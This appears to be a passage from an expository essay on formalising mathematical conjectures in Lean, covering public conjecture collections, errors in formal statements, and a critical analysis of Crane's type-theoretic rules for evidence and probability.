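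The project also left open a conjecture in Carneiro's sense. For finite magmas, nobody knows whether the law numbered 677 implies the law numbered 255. Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that it does not. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a single counterexample would disprove the implication, but failed searches cannot prove it. The conjecture would not have qualified for the keyword under Tao's final criterion, because nobody has even an informal proof either way.

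Even for implications that did qualify, the formal statement did not include the grounds. Contributors linked to the relevant chat discussion in a comment beside the statement, and Lean does not check comments.

### Public collections of open conjectures

Since May 2025, Google DeepMind has maintained a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems, 2,923 are solved ones, and 2,994 are textbook results, tests of definitions and other supporting material. Paul Erdős posed about half of the open problems.

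An open entry consists of an English version of the problem in a comment, some labels, the Lean statement and a `sorry`. For yes-or-no problems, contributors can add a `question` label, often when they do not know which answer to expect. This label is the closest the collection comes to recording a belief, but it does not affect what counts as a proof, and a solver may prove either the statement or its negation.

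One famous entry has already turned out to be false. The Jacobian conjecture concerned when a map defined by polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three-dimensional space and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it (Adamczewski 2026, *OEIS Open*). A Lean proof then confirmed the counterexample against the statement already in the collection. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit the counterexample, because it was written earlier. Until July, the entry had the same logical form as entries for conjectures that have not been refuted.

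AI systems now try to prove or refute these statements in large numbers. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) attempted 353 of the Erdős problems and solved nine. They also formalised a set of lesser-known conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and Adamczewski tested general-purpose language models on 492 of these. The best model on the full set, Claude Opus 4.8, proved or refuted 147 for at most $50 each. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the result is a poor guide to how well models would do on famous ones.

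Adamczewski's test accepts only a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. He chose this rule partly because he wanted definitive results, whereas other tests accept strong numerical evidence. He acknowledges that a model gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, even though mathematicians might regard that as settling the question for now.

### When the formal statement is wrong

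The maintainers of Formal Conjectures count a solution as correct if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. They also use separate programs to check that the solver has proved the original statement and has not tampered with a definition. These checks do not establish that the Lean statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of finished Lean proofs that compares each proof with its formal statement and, separately, the formal statement with its description in English.

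Mistakes of the second kind are common. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 of them, which the paper sorts into six types.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The translation drops a condition or confuses "for every" with "for some" | 140 |
| Semantic | A Lean definition behaves differently from what the translator expected | 103 |
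| Implicit convention | The source leaves out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Reporting | The wording changed as later texts repeated the problem | 15 |
| Syntactic | A misplaced bracket, for example, changes the meaning | 9 |
| Mathematical | The original problem contains a mistake | 1 |

One semantic error was in a definition meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

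The 291 corrections include only the mistakes that people noticed, so they do not give an error rate. An audit of 100 statements in an early release gives a better estimate, having found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample contained no open conjectures. Their error rate could well be higher, because people often discover a bad statement when they fail to write out a known proof, and open conjectures have no known proof.

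Other collections have similar faults. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and produced a formal demonstration of the fault in 398 cases. Because the variants overlap, these figures are not an error rate either. One problem was meant to be about the smallest period of a sequence, and its Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period. But the definition counted 0 as a period, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the theorem held whatever its conclusion was. A theorem that assumes a false conjecture has the same defect.

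Unreviewed machine translations seem to be much worse. *Magenta* (2026) analyzes errors in a language model's Lean translations of 30 competition problems. Another model judged that 67% of the translations Lean accepted as well-formed did not match the original problem. This figure is rough, because the judging model can make mistakes too.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, partly to find bad statements. When a prover settles an open problem, a person checks the statement before anyone announces a discovery, because such results mostly come from errors in translating the problem into Lean. This sensible check relies on an inference from evidence short of proof, that a statement proved too easily is probably wrong. The maintainers routinely reason this way, but they cannot record the inference in Lean as a reason to doubt an entry.

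Lean can express Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that it implies each of its instances and, in principle, a proof of every instance that Oliveira e Silva checked. It cannot express Pólya's inference that the confirmed instances make the conjecture more credible. The entry for the conjecture would be the same statement followed by `sorry` whether 2 × 10^18 instances had been proved or none. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have proposed letting visitors to the project's website vote on whether each conjecture is true. The votes would show what people believe, but they would be stored outside the logic, so no proof could use them.

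## A type of evidence for each proposition: Crane's rules

Crane's extension of type theory has a type for the evidence behind a conjecture A, written Prob(A) and called the probability type of A. Lean has no such built-in type. To conjecture A is to make the judgement a : Prob(A), read "a is evidence for A". Pieces of evidence are then terms, like proofs, and later arguments can take them as inputs.

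The idea follows Martin-Löf's account of truth. On that account, one explains what a proposition means by explaining what would count as a proof of it, and one may call it true on producing a proof. Crane wants evidence to do the same job for probability, which he expresses as an analogy:

proof : truth :: evidence : probability

"A is probable" therefore means that there is evidence for A, and does not involve a number. Pólya and Mazur wrote about plausible reasoning, but Crane thinks a conjecture must be more than plausible. Someone who conjectures A must believe, on the evidence, that A is likely.

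### Evidence before probability

Bayesians take a probability function Pr as given and call E evidence for A when Pr(A|E) is greater than Pr(A). As Crane points out, the probabilities then exist before anyone makes a judgement about evidence. In his system, a person must already have evidence for A to judge it probable. He also describes his account as independent of Weatherson's intuitionistic probability theory, which keeps numerical probabilities but changes the underlying logic.

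The two notions of evidence obey different laws. Suppose somebody picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. Let A be the claim that it is 2, and B the claim that it is even, so A implies B. We then learn that the number is prime, which leaves 2, 3, 5 and 7. The probability of A rises from 1/10 to 1/4, but the probability of B falls from 1/2 to 1/4. In the Bayesian sense, we have gained evidence for A and against B.

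This cannot happen in Crane's system, where evidence for A is always evidence for whatever A provably implies. Evidence in his sense therefore behaves more like a ground that makes a claim probable enough to assert than like something that only raises its probability, since anything A implies is at least as probable as A. That fits his standard for a conjecture, but it fits less well with one of his examples, in which the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is that each even number from 6 to 200 is the sum of two odd primes. Those 98 checks may raise one's confidence a little, but few mathematicians would call the conjecture likely on that basis alone.

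### The seven rules

A new type needs rules for forming it, constructing its members and using them. Crane gives seven, with examples about the weather.

**Formation.** If Γ ⊢ A : Type, then Γ ⊢ Prob(A) : Type.

Every proposition A has a probability type, Prob(A). Because Prob(A) is itself a type, one can also form Prob(Prob(A)), the type of evidence that there is evidence for A.

**Introduction.** If Γ ⊢ A : Type, then Γ, a : A ⊢ evid_A(a) : Prob(A).

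Any proof a of A yields a piece of evidence, evid_A(a), so proof is the strongest kind of evidence. For example, someone who sees rain through the window may conclude that it is probably raining.

**Implication.** In the simplest case, a proof f : A → B yields a function

imp_f : Prob(A) → Prob(B).

Rain implies wet roads, so evidence of rain is evidence of wet roads. More generally, the conclusion may depend on the piece of evidence. Let C(x) be a proposition for each x : Prob(A), and suppose d turns each proof a : A into a proof d(a) : C(evid_A(a)). Then every x : Prob(A) yields imp_d(x) : Prob(C(x)).

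**Computation for implication.** imp_d(evid_A(a)) ≡ evid(d(a)).

The symbol ≡ means that the two sides are the same by definition. One can derive the conclusion from a proof of A and then weaken the result to evidence, or weaken the proof of A to evidence and then apply imp. Both give the same piece of evidence.

**Inference.** Suppose again that C(x) is a proposition for each x : Prob(A), and that d(evid_A(a)) : C(evid_A(a)) for each a : A. Then inf_d(x) : C(x) for every x : Prob(A).

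The output of this rule belongs to C(x) itself, so the rule can turn evidence into proof. However, d may use a proof a only through the evidence evid_A(a). In Crane's example, snow implies that it is cold outside, but only through the evidence needed to judge that it is probably snowing. That evidence is then enough to establish that it is cold.

**Computation for inference.** inf_d(evid_A(a)) ≡ d(evid_A(a)).

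On evidence that comes from a proof, inf_d gives the same result as d.

**Zero.** Prob(0) = 0.

Under Crane's rules, there is no evidence for a contradiction. Together with imp, this rule means that nobody can have evidence for a claim that someone has refuted.

Crane states the restriction on inf loosely, writing d(evid_A(a)) in the premise without defining which expressions d qualify. If any function on proofs of A qualified, the identity function would too, and inf would turn every piece of evidence for A into a proof of A. If d had to work for every x : Prob(A), the rule would add nothing, because one could apply d directly. He needs a condition between these two.

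One of Crane's derivations suggests what he has in mind. Let f : A → B and g : B → C be proofs. Evidence x for A should lead to the same evidence for C whether one applies imp_f and then imp_g, or composes the two proofs and applies imp once. If x is evid_A(a), both routes give evid_C(g(f(a))) by the computation rule. Crane then uses inf to extend the equation to all evidence for A, on the grounds that his proof uses a only through evid_A(a). This is a reasonable use of the rule, but anyone implementing inf in a proof assistant would first have to state the restriction exactly.

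The general form of imp has an odder consequence. For x : Prob(A), let C(x) be the claim that some proof a of A has evid_A(a) = x. If x came from a proof, that proof establishes C(x), so imp turns every piece of evidence x for A into evidence that some proof of A would yield x. Crane thinks genuine evidence should meet this condition, since evidence for A must at least suggest that A has a proof. But few people would take the log of a computer search as a sign that some proof of Goldbach's conjecture, when converted to evidence by evid, would be identical to that log.

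If the underlying type theory is consistent, so are the rules, because we can read Prob(A) as A itself. Then evid returns its input, imp_d and inf_d are both d, and all seven rules hold. This reading suits a mathematician who refuses to conjecture anything without a proof, and Crane wants his logic to allow for such a person. It also means that the rules do not guarantee any evidence beyond proofs. When a law fails in this system, it cannot be derived from the rules, but they do not refute it.

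### Goldbach's conjecture in the system

Let G be the strong Goldbach conjecture and W the weak one, and let f : G → W be the subtract-3 proof that the first implies the second. Suppose that a number theorist accepts Oliveira e Silva's search as evidence for G. We give that evidence a name, e : Prob(G). The implication rule then yields

imp_f(e) : Prob(W).

This is the step from conjecturing A to conjecturing B that Crane complained no formal theory justified. It needs no probability function or threshold. The new term also records its origin, since it contains the names of the evidence and of the proof used to transfer it to B.

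If somebody later finds a proof g of the strong conjecture, the computation rule gives imp_f(evid_G(g)) ≡ evid_W(f(g)), so g provides the same evidence for the weak conjecture whichever way one derives it.

Part of this is easy to reproduce in Lean, with `weak_of_strong` as the name for f:

```lean
axiom Prob : Prop → Type
axiom imp {A B : Prop} : (A → B) → Prob A → Prob B
axiom search : Prob Goldbach
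#check imp weak_of_strong search   -- Prob WeakGoldbach
```

The constant `search` is a more modest assumption than an axiom that declares Goldbach's conjecture true. With these declarations alone, `search` gives evidence for the weak conjecture but no proof. The command `#print axioms` would show which results depend on `search`.

The evidence e supports individual cases too. G is a statement of the form ∏ S(n), where S(n) is the claim that n is the sum of two primes and n ranges over the even numbers greater than 2. Applying a proof of G to a particular n gives a proof of S(n). The implication rule lifts this step to evidence, and doing so for every n gives

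Prob(∏ S(n)) → ∏ Prob(S(n)).

Anyone with evidence for Goldbach's conjecture therefore has evidence that 10^100 is the sum of two primes, although the search stopped far short of that number. For 28, there is also evidence from the proof 28 = 5 + 23. Evidence from a proof is plainly better, but the seven rules give no way to rank evidence.

None of the rules lets us derive e from the search. Each successful check is a proof of some S(n), so the introduction rule turns it into evidence for that S(n). But evidence for G has to come from a proof of G, from evidence for something that implies G, or from outside the rules. In the example, the number theorist simply declared that the search counts as evidence for G. Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, describe how a number theorist might defend this. They may have found that claims which passed a similarly large number of checks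 usually turned out to be true, and may conjecture Goldbach's claim on that basis. The defence is only as good as the track record of such claims, which includes Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, which turned out to be false after 900 million successes.

Adding Pólya's pattern as an eighth rule, without restriction, would make Crane's system inconsistent. The rule would derive evidence for A from a proof that A implies B and a proof of B. Let A be the empty type, 0, and B any theorem. A function from 0 to B always exists, so the rule would supply a member of Prob(0), which is empty. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because it multiplies the credence in A by 1/P(B), which leaves a credence of zero at zero. Crane's system has no numerical credences, so a version of Pólya's rule would need some other condition to exclude claims that cannot be true.

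### Splitting and combining evidence

Evidence for "A and B" splits into evidence for each part. Two functions, which take a pair ⟨a, b⟩ and return a and b respectively, show that A × B implies A and that it implies B. Applying imp to both functions gives

Prob(A × B) → Prob(A) × Prob(B).

For "or", the derivation starts from the parts. Attaching the right label turns a proof of A, or a proof of B, into a proof of A + B. Given labelled evidence for one of the two, one applies imp to the matching function:

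Prob(A) + Prob(B) → Prob(A + B).

A similar law holds for "there exists". Evidence that a particular x has some property is evidence that something has it:

∑ Prob(B(x)) → Prob(∑ B(x)).

Crane holds that these laws do not reverse in general. For "or", take Goldbach's conjecture, G. A mathematician who adopts excluded middle as an axiom has a term of G + ¬G and so, by the introduction rule, has evidence for it. That evidence favours neither G nor ¬G. Similarly, one can have good reasons to think that Mertens's inequality fails for some n without having evidence against it for any particular n.

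The case of "and" is more surprising, because proofs of A and of B always combine. According to Crane, evidence for A and evidence for B may not be compatible as evidence for both at once. For example, in 1923 Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood published two conjectures about primes. One implies that every pattern of gaps between primes occurs infinitely often, unless divisibility by some small prime rules it out. The other implies that, for y of at least 2, no run of y consecutive numbers starting at 3 or later contains more primes than the run from 1 to y. Tables of primes supported both. In 1974 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true, so it would have been a mistake to combine the support for each into support for the pair.

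This example also shows that refusing to combine evidence does not remove every difficulty, because the evidence for the two conjectures is contradictory even when it is not combined. Let T and S be the conjectures, with x as evidence for T and y as evidence for S. By Hensley and Richards's theorem, any proof of T gives a refutation of S. Applying the implication rule to that refutation and y gives a member of Prob(0), which is empty. So any proof of T leads to a contradiction, which means that T is refuted. Applying the rule to this refutation and x gives a member of Prob(0) again, which is a contradiction.

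Crane and Wilhelm use numbers to explain the failure to combine. Their type Typ is closely related to the probability type, and Typ(A) means that A is typical. It has the same formation and introduction rules, a simple form of the implication rule and a zero rule, but no inference rule. They interpret judgements using credal states, each representing the credences a rational person might have. Someone may judge A true if its credence is 1 in every state the context allows, and typical if its credence is at least 1 − ε in every such state, where ε is a small tolerance. They prove that the rules are sound for this interpretation, meaning that the rules never lead from judgements that meet these standards to one that does not.

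They then give a case with three possibilities, whose credences are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Let A hold in the first two and B in the last two. With ε = 1/3 the threshold is 2/3. A and B each have credence 3/4 and pass, but "A and B" holds only in the middle possibility, so it has credence 1/2 and fails. Similarly, at a threshold of 0.9, each of the ten claims that the distant digit of π is not 0, not 1 and so on passes, but their conjunction fails. These claims are also a counterexample to the converse of the law for "every", which would make evidence for each instance enough for the general claim.

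The soundness proof covers only a fragment of Crane's full system. Crane and Wilhelm include "and", "or" and the empty type but leave out function types, so the fragment cannot express implications or negations as propositions. They also treat all members of a type as the same, which loses the record of where a piece of evidence came from. In *Imprecise Probabilities as a Semantics for Intuitive Probabilistic Reasoning*, Crane (2019) proves a related connection between his framework and sets of probability functions. Both results use numbers to interpret the rules, but the rules themselves contain no numbers.

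In the full system, function types let one get part of the way towards combining evidence. Suppose that y is evidence for B. Given a proof a of A, the function that takes b to ⟨a, b⟩ shows that B implies A × B, so imp turns y into evidence for A × B. Anyone with y can therefore turn a proof of A into a member of Prob(A × B). Applying imp to this step gives

Prob(A) × Prob(B) → Prob(Prob(A × B)).

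So two separate pieces of evidence yield evidence that there is evidence for both claims. Removing the extra Prob would require applying inf to the step from a to Prob(A × B). That step uses the proof a itself, not only evid_A(a), so the restriction on inf appears to forbid it. Whether evidence combines in Crane's system depends on this restriction, which is the only condition he leaves vague.

### Evidence for an implication

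A mathematician often has a proof of one claim and only evidence for another. Crane derives several laws for such cases. The laws for "if A, then B" are separate from those for "not A, or B" and "it is not the case that A holds and B fails", because the three statements are not equivalent in constructive type theory.

| What one has | What follows |
|---|---|
| evidence for A and a proof of A → B | evidence for A × B |
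| a proof of A and evidence for A → B | evidence for A × B |
| a proof of A and evidence for ¬A + B | evidence for B |
| evidence for A and a proof of ¬(A × ¬B) | evidence for A × ¬¬B |
| a proof of A and evidence for ¬(A × ¬B) | evidence for A × ¬¬B |

The top row strengthens the Goldbach example. The function h that takes a proof g of the strong conjecture to the pair ⟨g, f(g)⟩ proves G → G × W, so imp_h(e) is evidence for both conjectures together. So evidence for A and evidence for B do combine when one derives the second from the first.

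The next row is derived in almost the same way. Given a proof a of A, any proof k of A → B gives the pair ⟨a, k(a)⟩, so A → B implies A × B, and imp turns evidence for A → B into evidence for A × B. The last two rows end in ¬¬B because one cannot in general remove the double negation without excluded middle.

Each row of the table combines one proof with one piece of evidence. The table omits one such combination, evidence for A with a proof of ¬A + B, from which Crane derives an outright proof of B. If one has only evidence for both A and A → B, the rules yield only Prob(Prob(B)).

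Crane and Wilhelm show why one should not expect more. In a version of their system based on classical logic, a claim is typical if it holds in nearly all of a large set of possible worlds. They take 100 worlds and a tolerance of 1/10, so a typical claim must hold in at least 91. A holds in 91 worlds, B holds in 82 of those, and both fail in the other nine. "If A, then B" is false only in the nine worlds where A holds without B, so it holds in 91. Both A and the implication are typical, but B is not, because it holds in only 82 worlds. The same happens when a mathematician argues from a likely claim by a likely step, because the exceptions to each add up.

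### Conditional evidence and independence

In ordinary probability theory, the conditional probability of B given A is a number. Crane instead defines a type of conditional evidence for B, relative to a particular piece of evidence a for A:

Prob(B | a) := ∑ (imp_pr(x) = a), with x ranging over Prob(A × B).

Here pr is the function that takes a proof of "A and B" and keeps only the proof of A. A member of this type is a pair consisting of evidence x for "A and B" and a proof that discarding the part about B turns x back into a.

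The evidence for both Goldbach conjectures, which we obtained by applying imp_h to e, fits this definition. If we discard the weak conjecture, we undo the pairing and get e back, by the same kind of argument that Crane uses for joining two proofs. So the evidence e for the strong conjecture yields conditional evidence for the weak one.

The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes differ by 2, can take the place of the weak conjecture in this example. A random model of the primes predicts that this and Goldbach's conjecture are both true, so a mathematician might accept the model as evidence for the two together. Discarding the part about twin primes leaves the model's support for Goldbach's conjecture, which the rules don't require to be the same as the computer search e. The mathematician could then conjecture both claims without having conditional evidence for the twin prime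 conjecture given e. Crane acknowledges that it may seem counterintuitive for a conditional conjecture to require more than a joint one, since a already supplies evidence for one of the two claims. He explains that a also limits what can count as evidence for the other.

The law of total probability recovers the probability of "A and B" by splitting A into separate cases and adding up their contributions. Crane's counterpart is an equivalence of types:

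Prob(A × B) ≃ ∑ Prob(B | a), with a ranging over Prob(A).

Two types are equivalent if there is a function in each direction and the two functions undo each other. The left-to-right function takes joint evidence x, computes the evidence a that x contains for A, and returns a together with x and the trivial proof that they match. The right-to-left function keeps x and drops the rest. For any function from one type to another, one can sort the inputs by their outputs and then put them back together without losing anything. The equivalence applies this general fact to the function that discards B, so it is correct but reveals little about evidence in particular.

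For independence, Crane uses the function that splits joint evidence into two parts. He calls A and B independent if

Prob(A × B) → Prob(A) × Prob(B)

is an equivalence. Every pair of pieces of evidence, one for A and one for B, then comes from joint evidence, and essentially only one piece of joint evidence gives that pair. The formula resembles the numerical definition, Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B), but × here forms pairs and multiplies nothing. He intends it to express that evidence for one claim neither supports nor undermines evidence for the other. He defines conditional independence in the same way, with evidence conditional on each c : Prob(C) in place of plain evidence.

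The definition gives the wrong result for claims that exclude each other. For example, the 10^100th digit of π cannot be both 7 and 8, so the zero rule leaves no evidence for the conjunction of those two claims. By the argument about Hardy and Littlewood's conjectures, there is also no pair made up of evidence for one claim and evidence for the other. The splitting function therefore maps one empty type to another, so it is an equivalence and the claims count as independent. In ordinary probability theory they are dependent, because learning that the digit is 7 reduces the probability that it is 8 from 1/10 to zero.

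Crane places these definitions in homotopy type theory, an extension of Martin-Löf's system that interprets types as spaces. Its univalence axiom makes equivalent types identical, so equivalent propositions have equivalent bodies of evidence. For example, evidence for "A and B" corresponds exactly to evidence for "B and A". This is much weaker than the probabilistic law that logically equivalent statements have equal probabilities, which requires logical omniscience. In Crane's system, evidence for A yields evidence for B only through a function that somebody has constructed. Someone with evidence for A who has not found the proof that A implies B cannot write down imp_f, and so need not regard B as probable.

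Crane considers but omits a further axiom for "or", under which evidence for A + B would always be evidence for A or evidence for B. Without it, a body of evidence can support a disjunction more strongly than its parts, as in Dempster and Shafer's theory of belief functions.

### How far the work has gone

The 2018 paper briefly presents a larger project. Crane refers readers to a full version, then in preparation, for more on the contrast with Bayesian evidence and how to compare the strength of evidence. That version does not seem to have appeared. nLab's *David Corfield probability* lists the paper with the note "longer version in progress", and Crane's *Featured Articles* includes only the short version.

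Crane now calls the framework "intuitive probabilistic reasoning" and applies it to legal argument, scientific hypotheses and common sense as well as mathematics. The abstract of the ICTP talk *A Formal Framework for Intuitive Probabilistic Reasoning* presents the framework as independent of Bayesian decision theory but complementary to it.

As far as the published record shows, the system has not been fully checked by computer either. In 2018 Crane reported that parts of it existed in UniMath, a library of formal mathematics based on univalence, but he did not specify which parts and left the rest for future work. Anyone completing the formalisation would have to include the inference rule and decide exactly which expressions d it accepts.

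## Where the evidence rules fail: false conjectures, decidable claims and strength

The most serious problems in Crane's system come from three precisely stated rules, not from the vague inference rule. The three rules are that a proof of A gives evidence for A, a proof that A implies B turns evidence for A into evidence for B, and nothing is evidence for a contradiction. Together they rule out misleading evidence. For Goldbach's conjecture and many other claims, they also turn evidence into proof. Crane derives some of these consequences, and the others follow in a line or two from results in his paper.

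### False conjectures

Suppose somebody refutes A by giving a function f : A → 0. The implication rule then gives imp_f : Prob(A) → Prob(0), and Prob(0) is empty by the zero rule. A function into an empty type cannot have any inputs, so Prob(A) is empty too. Crane takes this step in one of his derivations but does not discuss what it means for conjectures that people once had reason to believe.

Let P be Pólya's conjecture about prime factors. Tanaka found that P fails at n = 906,150,257, a case that any proof of P would have to cover. His counterexample therefore yields a refutation of P, and Prob(P) has no members.

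The rules do not mention time, so Prob(P) was already empty in 1919. A mathematician who declared in 1950 that the known successes were evidence for P, x : Prob(P), had made an inconsistent assumption from which one could have derived 2 = 5, although nobody then knew how. If a conjecture later proves false, Crane's rules imply that its apparent support was never evidence. They do not allow us to say that the evidence was misleading or that it has lost its force.

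People do talk about knowledge in this way, since nobody says that mathematicians used to know that P was true. But the successes that supported P were much like those that now support Goldbach's conjecture. If only one set is evidence, a mathematician cannot find out which without settling the conjectures.

The comparison with knowledge is quite close. Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, add an operator K to constructive logic. KA means that someone has verified that A has a proof, perhaps by relying on an authority, without necessarily having the proof. They accept A → KA, because checking a proof is one way of verifying a claim. They also accept KA → ¬¬A, that "known propositions cannot be false". Given the other laws for K, this is equivalent to saying that nobody can know a contradiction, which is the counterpart of Crane's zero rule. His rules put evidence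 in the same position:

A → Prob(A) → ¬¬A.

The second arrow restates the argument above, since evidence for A and a refutation of A together give a contradiction. Artemov and Protopopescu take a verification to be evidence "considered sufficiently conclusive for practical purposes". That standard is reasonable for knowledge, but someone who offers a conjecture does not usually claim to meet it.

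### Claims that a computation would settle

Crane also derives the law

Prob(A) × (A + ¬A) → A.

The derivation goes by cases on the term of A + ¬A. If the term contains a proof of A, the derivation returns that proof. If it contains a refutation, the evidence for A yields a contradiction, from which A follows.

Let D again be the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. The program that computes the digit gives a term of D + ¬D without axioms, so anybody with evidence for D can write down a proof term for D. The same is true of ¬D, which most people would consider much more likely.

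There are ten claims of this kind, that the digit is not 0, not 1 and so on up to not 9. Nine are true, and the computation would prove them, so by the introduction rule there is evidence for each. The other is false, so there is no evidence for it. But the reason for giving each claim a credence of 0.9 is the same for all ten, and it cannot count as evidence for every claim because one of them is false.

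Crane admits that his law seems counterintuitive at first, but replies that a term of A + ¬A already contains either a proof of A or a refutation of it. In the first case, A was provable without the evidence. In the second, the refutation contradicts the evidence. This answers the worry that the law creates truths from weak grounds, but it does not help someone who has the program for the digit and cannot run it, which is when evidence short of proof would be useful. Crane's system avoids one kind of logical omniscience, since nobody can use an implication before finding a proof of it, but the law introduces another by treating having a program as equivalent to knowing its output.

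Crane does not combine this law with his law for general statements, but doing so gives a proof of Goldbach's conjecture from any evidence for it. Evidence for the conjecture, G, gives evidence for each instance S(n), that n is the sum of two primes. Each S(n) is decidable, so the evidence for it gives a proof of it:

Prob(∏ S(n)) → ∏ Prob(S(n)) → ∏ S(n).

The last type is G itself. The resulting proof term is essentially the short program that searches for a suitable pair of primes. That program is not a proof by itself, but evidence e : Prob(G) completes it, because a failed search at any n would then give a contradiction. So assuming that Oliveira e Silva's computations are evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, in Crane's sense, means assuming the conjecture.

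The argument works for any claim that every number passes a given test that a computer could carry out, including the conjectures of Fermat, Pólya and Mertens. It does not work for the twin prime conjecture, T, because each instance of T says that there is a pair of twin primes above some number N, and a search for such a pair may never end if there is none. Evidence for T therefore gives only ¬¬T.

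### Adding excluded middle

Most mathematicians accept excluded middle for every proposition, and for them Crane's law turns all evidence into proof. One can check this in Lean by adding two declarations to the earlier sketch, in which `search` was the assumed evidence for Goldbach's conjecture:

```lean
axiom zero : Prob False → False
theorem goldbach : Goldbach :=
  Classical.byContradiction fun h => zero (imp h search)
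```

`False` is Lean's contradiction, and `h` is an assumed refutation of the conjecture. Replacing Goldbach's conjecture with the twin prime conjecture would make no difference. Crane's reply about A + ¬A is weaker here, because a term that comes from an axiom does not contain a proof of either side.

A theorem in Crane's paper leads to a similar result. He considers the statement that for every piece of evidence a for A, some proof x of A has evid_A(x) = a. He writes that requiring this would defeat the purpose of a logic of evidence, since every conjecture would then come with a proof. But he proves its double negation for each a:

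¬¬ ∑ (evid_A(x) = a), with x ranging over A.

Crane's argument starts from his earlier result that a yields evidence that a matching proof exists. That evidence would contradict any refutation of the existence of a matching proof, so no such refutation is possible. Excluded middle removes the double negation, leaving the statement he wanted to avoid. Homotopy type theory has to restrict excluded middle to types with at most one member, so there the conclusion is only that a matching proof exists, without a way to pick one out, which is hardly better for Crane.

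He interprets the doubly negated theorem as permission to conjecture only what one can prove. Adding excluded middle makes this a requirement.

Crane and Wilhelm's related logic of typicality does not have this problem. In its classical version, if a claim holds in enough worlds to be typical, the statement that it is typical is true in every world. Suppose A holds in 95 of 100 worlds and the tolerance is 1/10. Then A is typical even in the five worlds where it is false. "A implies a contradiction" is true in those five worlds, but this does not make a contradiction typical, because an implication is guaranteed to carry typicality from one claim to another only if it holds in every world.

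Restricting Crane's implication rule in the same way, to proofs that do not depend on any assumptions, would block his derivation by cases, which applies the rule to an assumed refutation of A. It would not solve the problem with the digit of π. For each k from 0 to 9, evidence for k = 7 still gives a proof of k = 7. When k is 7, the proof is trivial. When k is any other digit, arithmetic refutes the equation without assumptions, so there is no evidence for it. Type theory allows one to substitute for k any expression that stands for a digit, including the program that computes the 10^100th digit of π. This again gives a function from Prob(D) to D.

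Crane's paper does not seem to have any published reviews or replies, so his remark about A + ¬A is the only recorded response to these difficulties.

### Evidence from checked cases

All seven rules remain valid when one reads Prob(A) as A, so without added assumptions they provide evidence only for theorems. This is why the computer search for Goldbach's conjecture had to be added as an assumption.

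A rule that a claim has evidence once it has passed enough tests would be inconsistent with the other seven rules, however many tests it required. If the number is N, consider the claim that every positive whole number is at most N. It passes the first N tests and fails the next, so the new rule would give evidence for a claim that has a refutation. More careful rules, such as one that also required a good track record for similar conjectures, would have the same problem if they ever supported a false claim.

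### Dropping the zero rule

Since the zero rule excludes misleading evidence, one could try dropping it. Suppose that x is evidence for A and f refutes A. Prob(0) can now have members, and imp_f(x) is one of them. But there is a function from 0 to every proposition B, so the implication rule turns evidence for 0 into evidence for B.

Anyone who kept the old evidence for Pólya's conjecture after learning of Tanaka's counterexample would have evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, for its negation and for 2 = 5. These would not be proofs, so the system would remain consistent, but evidence would no longer distinguish one claim from another. Artemov and Protopopescu's weaker logic for belief leaves out KA → ¬¬A to allow false beliefs. The same derivation works there, so someone who believes one refuted claim believes every claim.

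A mathematician who learned of the counterexample would give up the evidence for Pólya's conjecture. Type theory cannot represent this, because whatever follows from some assumptions still follows when more are added. A refutation therefore cannot cancel a piece of Crane's evidence, even though support for a conjecture is defeasible.

### Double negation and lax logic

The rules are also compatible with readings that have little to do with evidence. For example, Prob(A) can be read as ¬¬A, and the main rules are easy to check one at a time under this reading.

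- **Formation.** If A is a type, so is ¬¬A.
- **Introduction.** A proof of A contradicts any refutation of A, so it gives a member of ¬¬A.
- **Implication.** Let f be a proof that A implies B. Any refutation of B would, together with f, refute A. So if A cannot have a refutation, neither can B. The general form of the rule also needs the principle that functions with the same values are equal, which Crane assumes elsewhere.
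- **Zero.** ¬¬0 is the type (0 → 0) → 0. The function that returns its input is a member of 0 → 0, so a member of ¬¬0 would give a contradiction. The type is therefore empty.

Whether the inference rule holds depends on which functions on proofs of A qualify, a restriction that Crane leaves vague. If every function qualified, the rule would remove double negations in general, which constructive logic does not allow.

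So these four rules do not distinguish having evidence for a claim from having a proof that nobody can refute it. Such a proof is much stronger than not having found a refutation. The chain A → Prob(A) → ¬¬A also makes ¬¬A the weakest possible reading of Prob(A) and A the strongest. For Goldbach's conjecture, G, ¬¬G implies G, so the two readings are equivalent, and any account of evidence that satisfies the rules makes Prob(G) equivalent to G.

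Artemov and Protopopescu reject double negation as an account of knowledge. Valery Glivenko proved that ¬¬A has a proof in constructive propositional logic exactly when A has one in classical propositional logic. If knowing A meant having a proof of ¬¬A, a constructive mathematician would therefore know every classical tautology, including G + ¬G.

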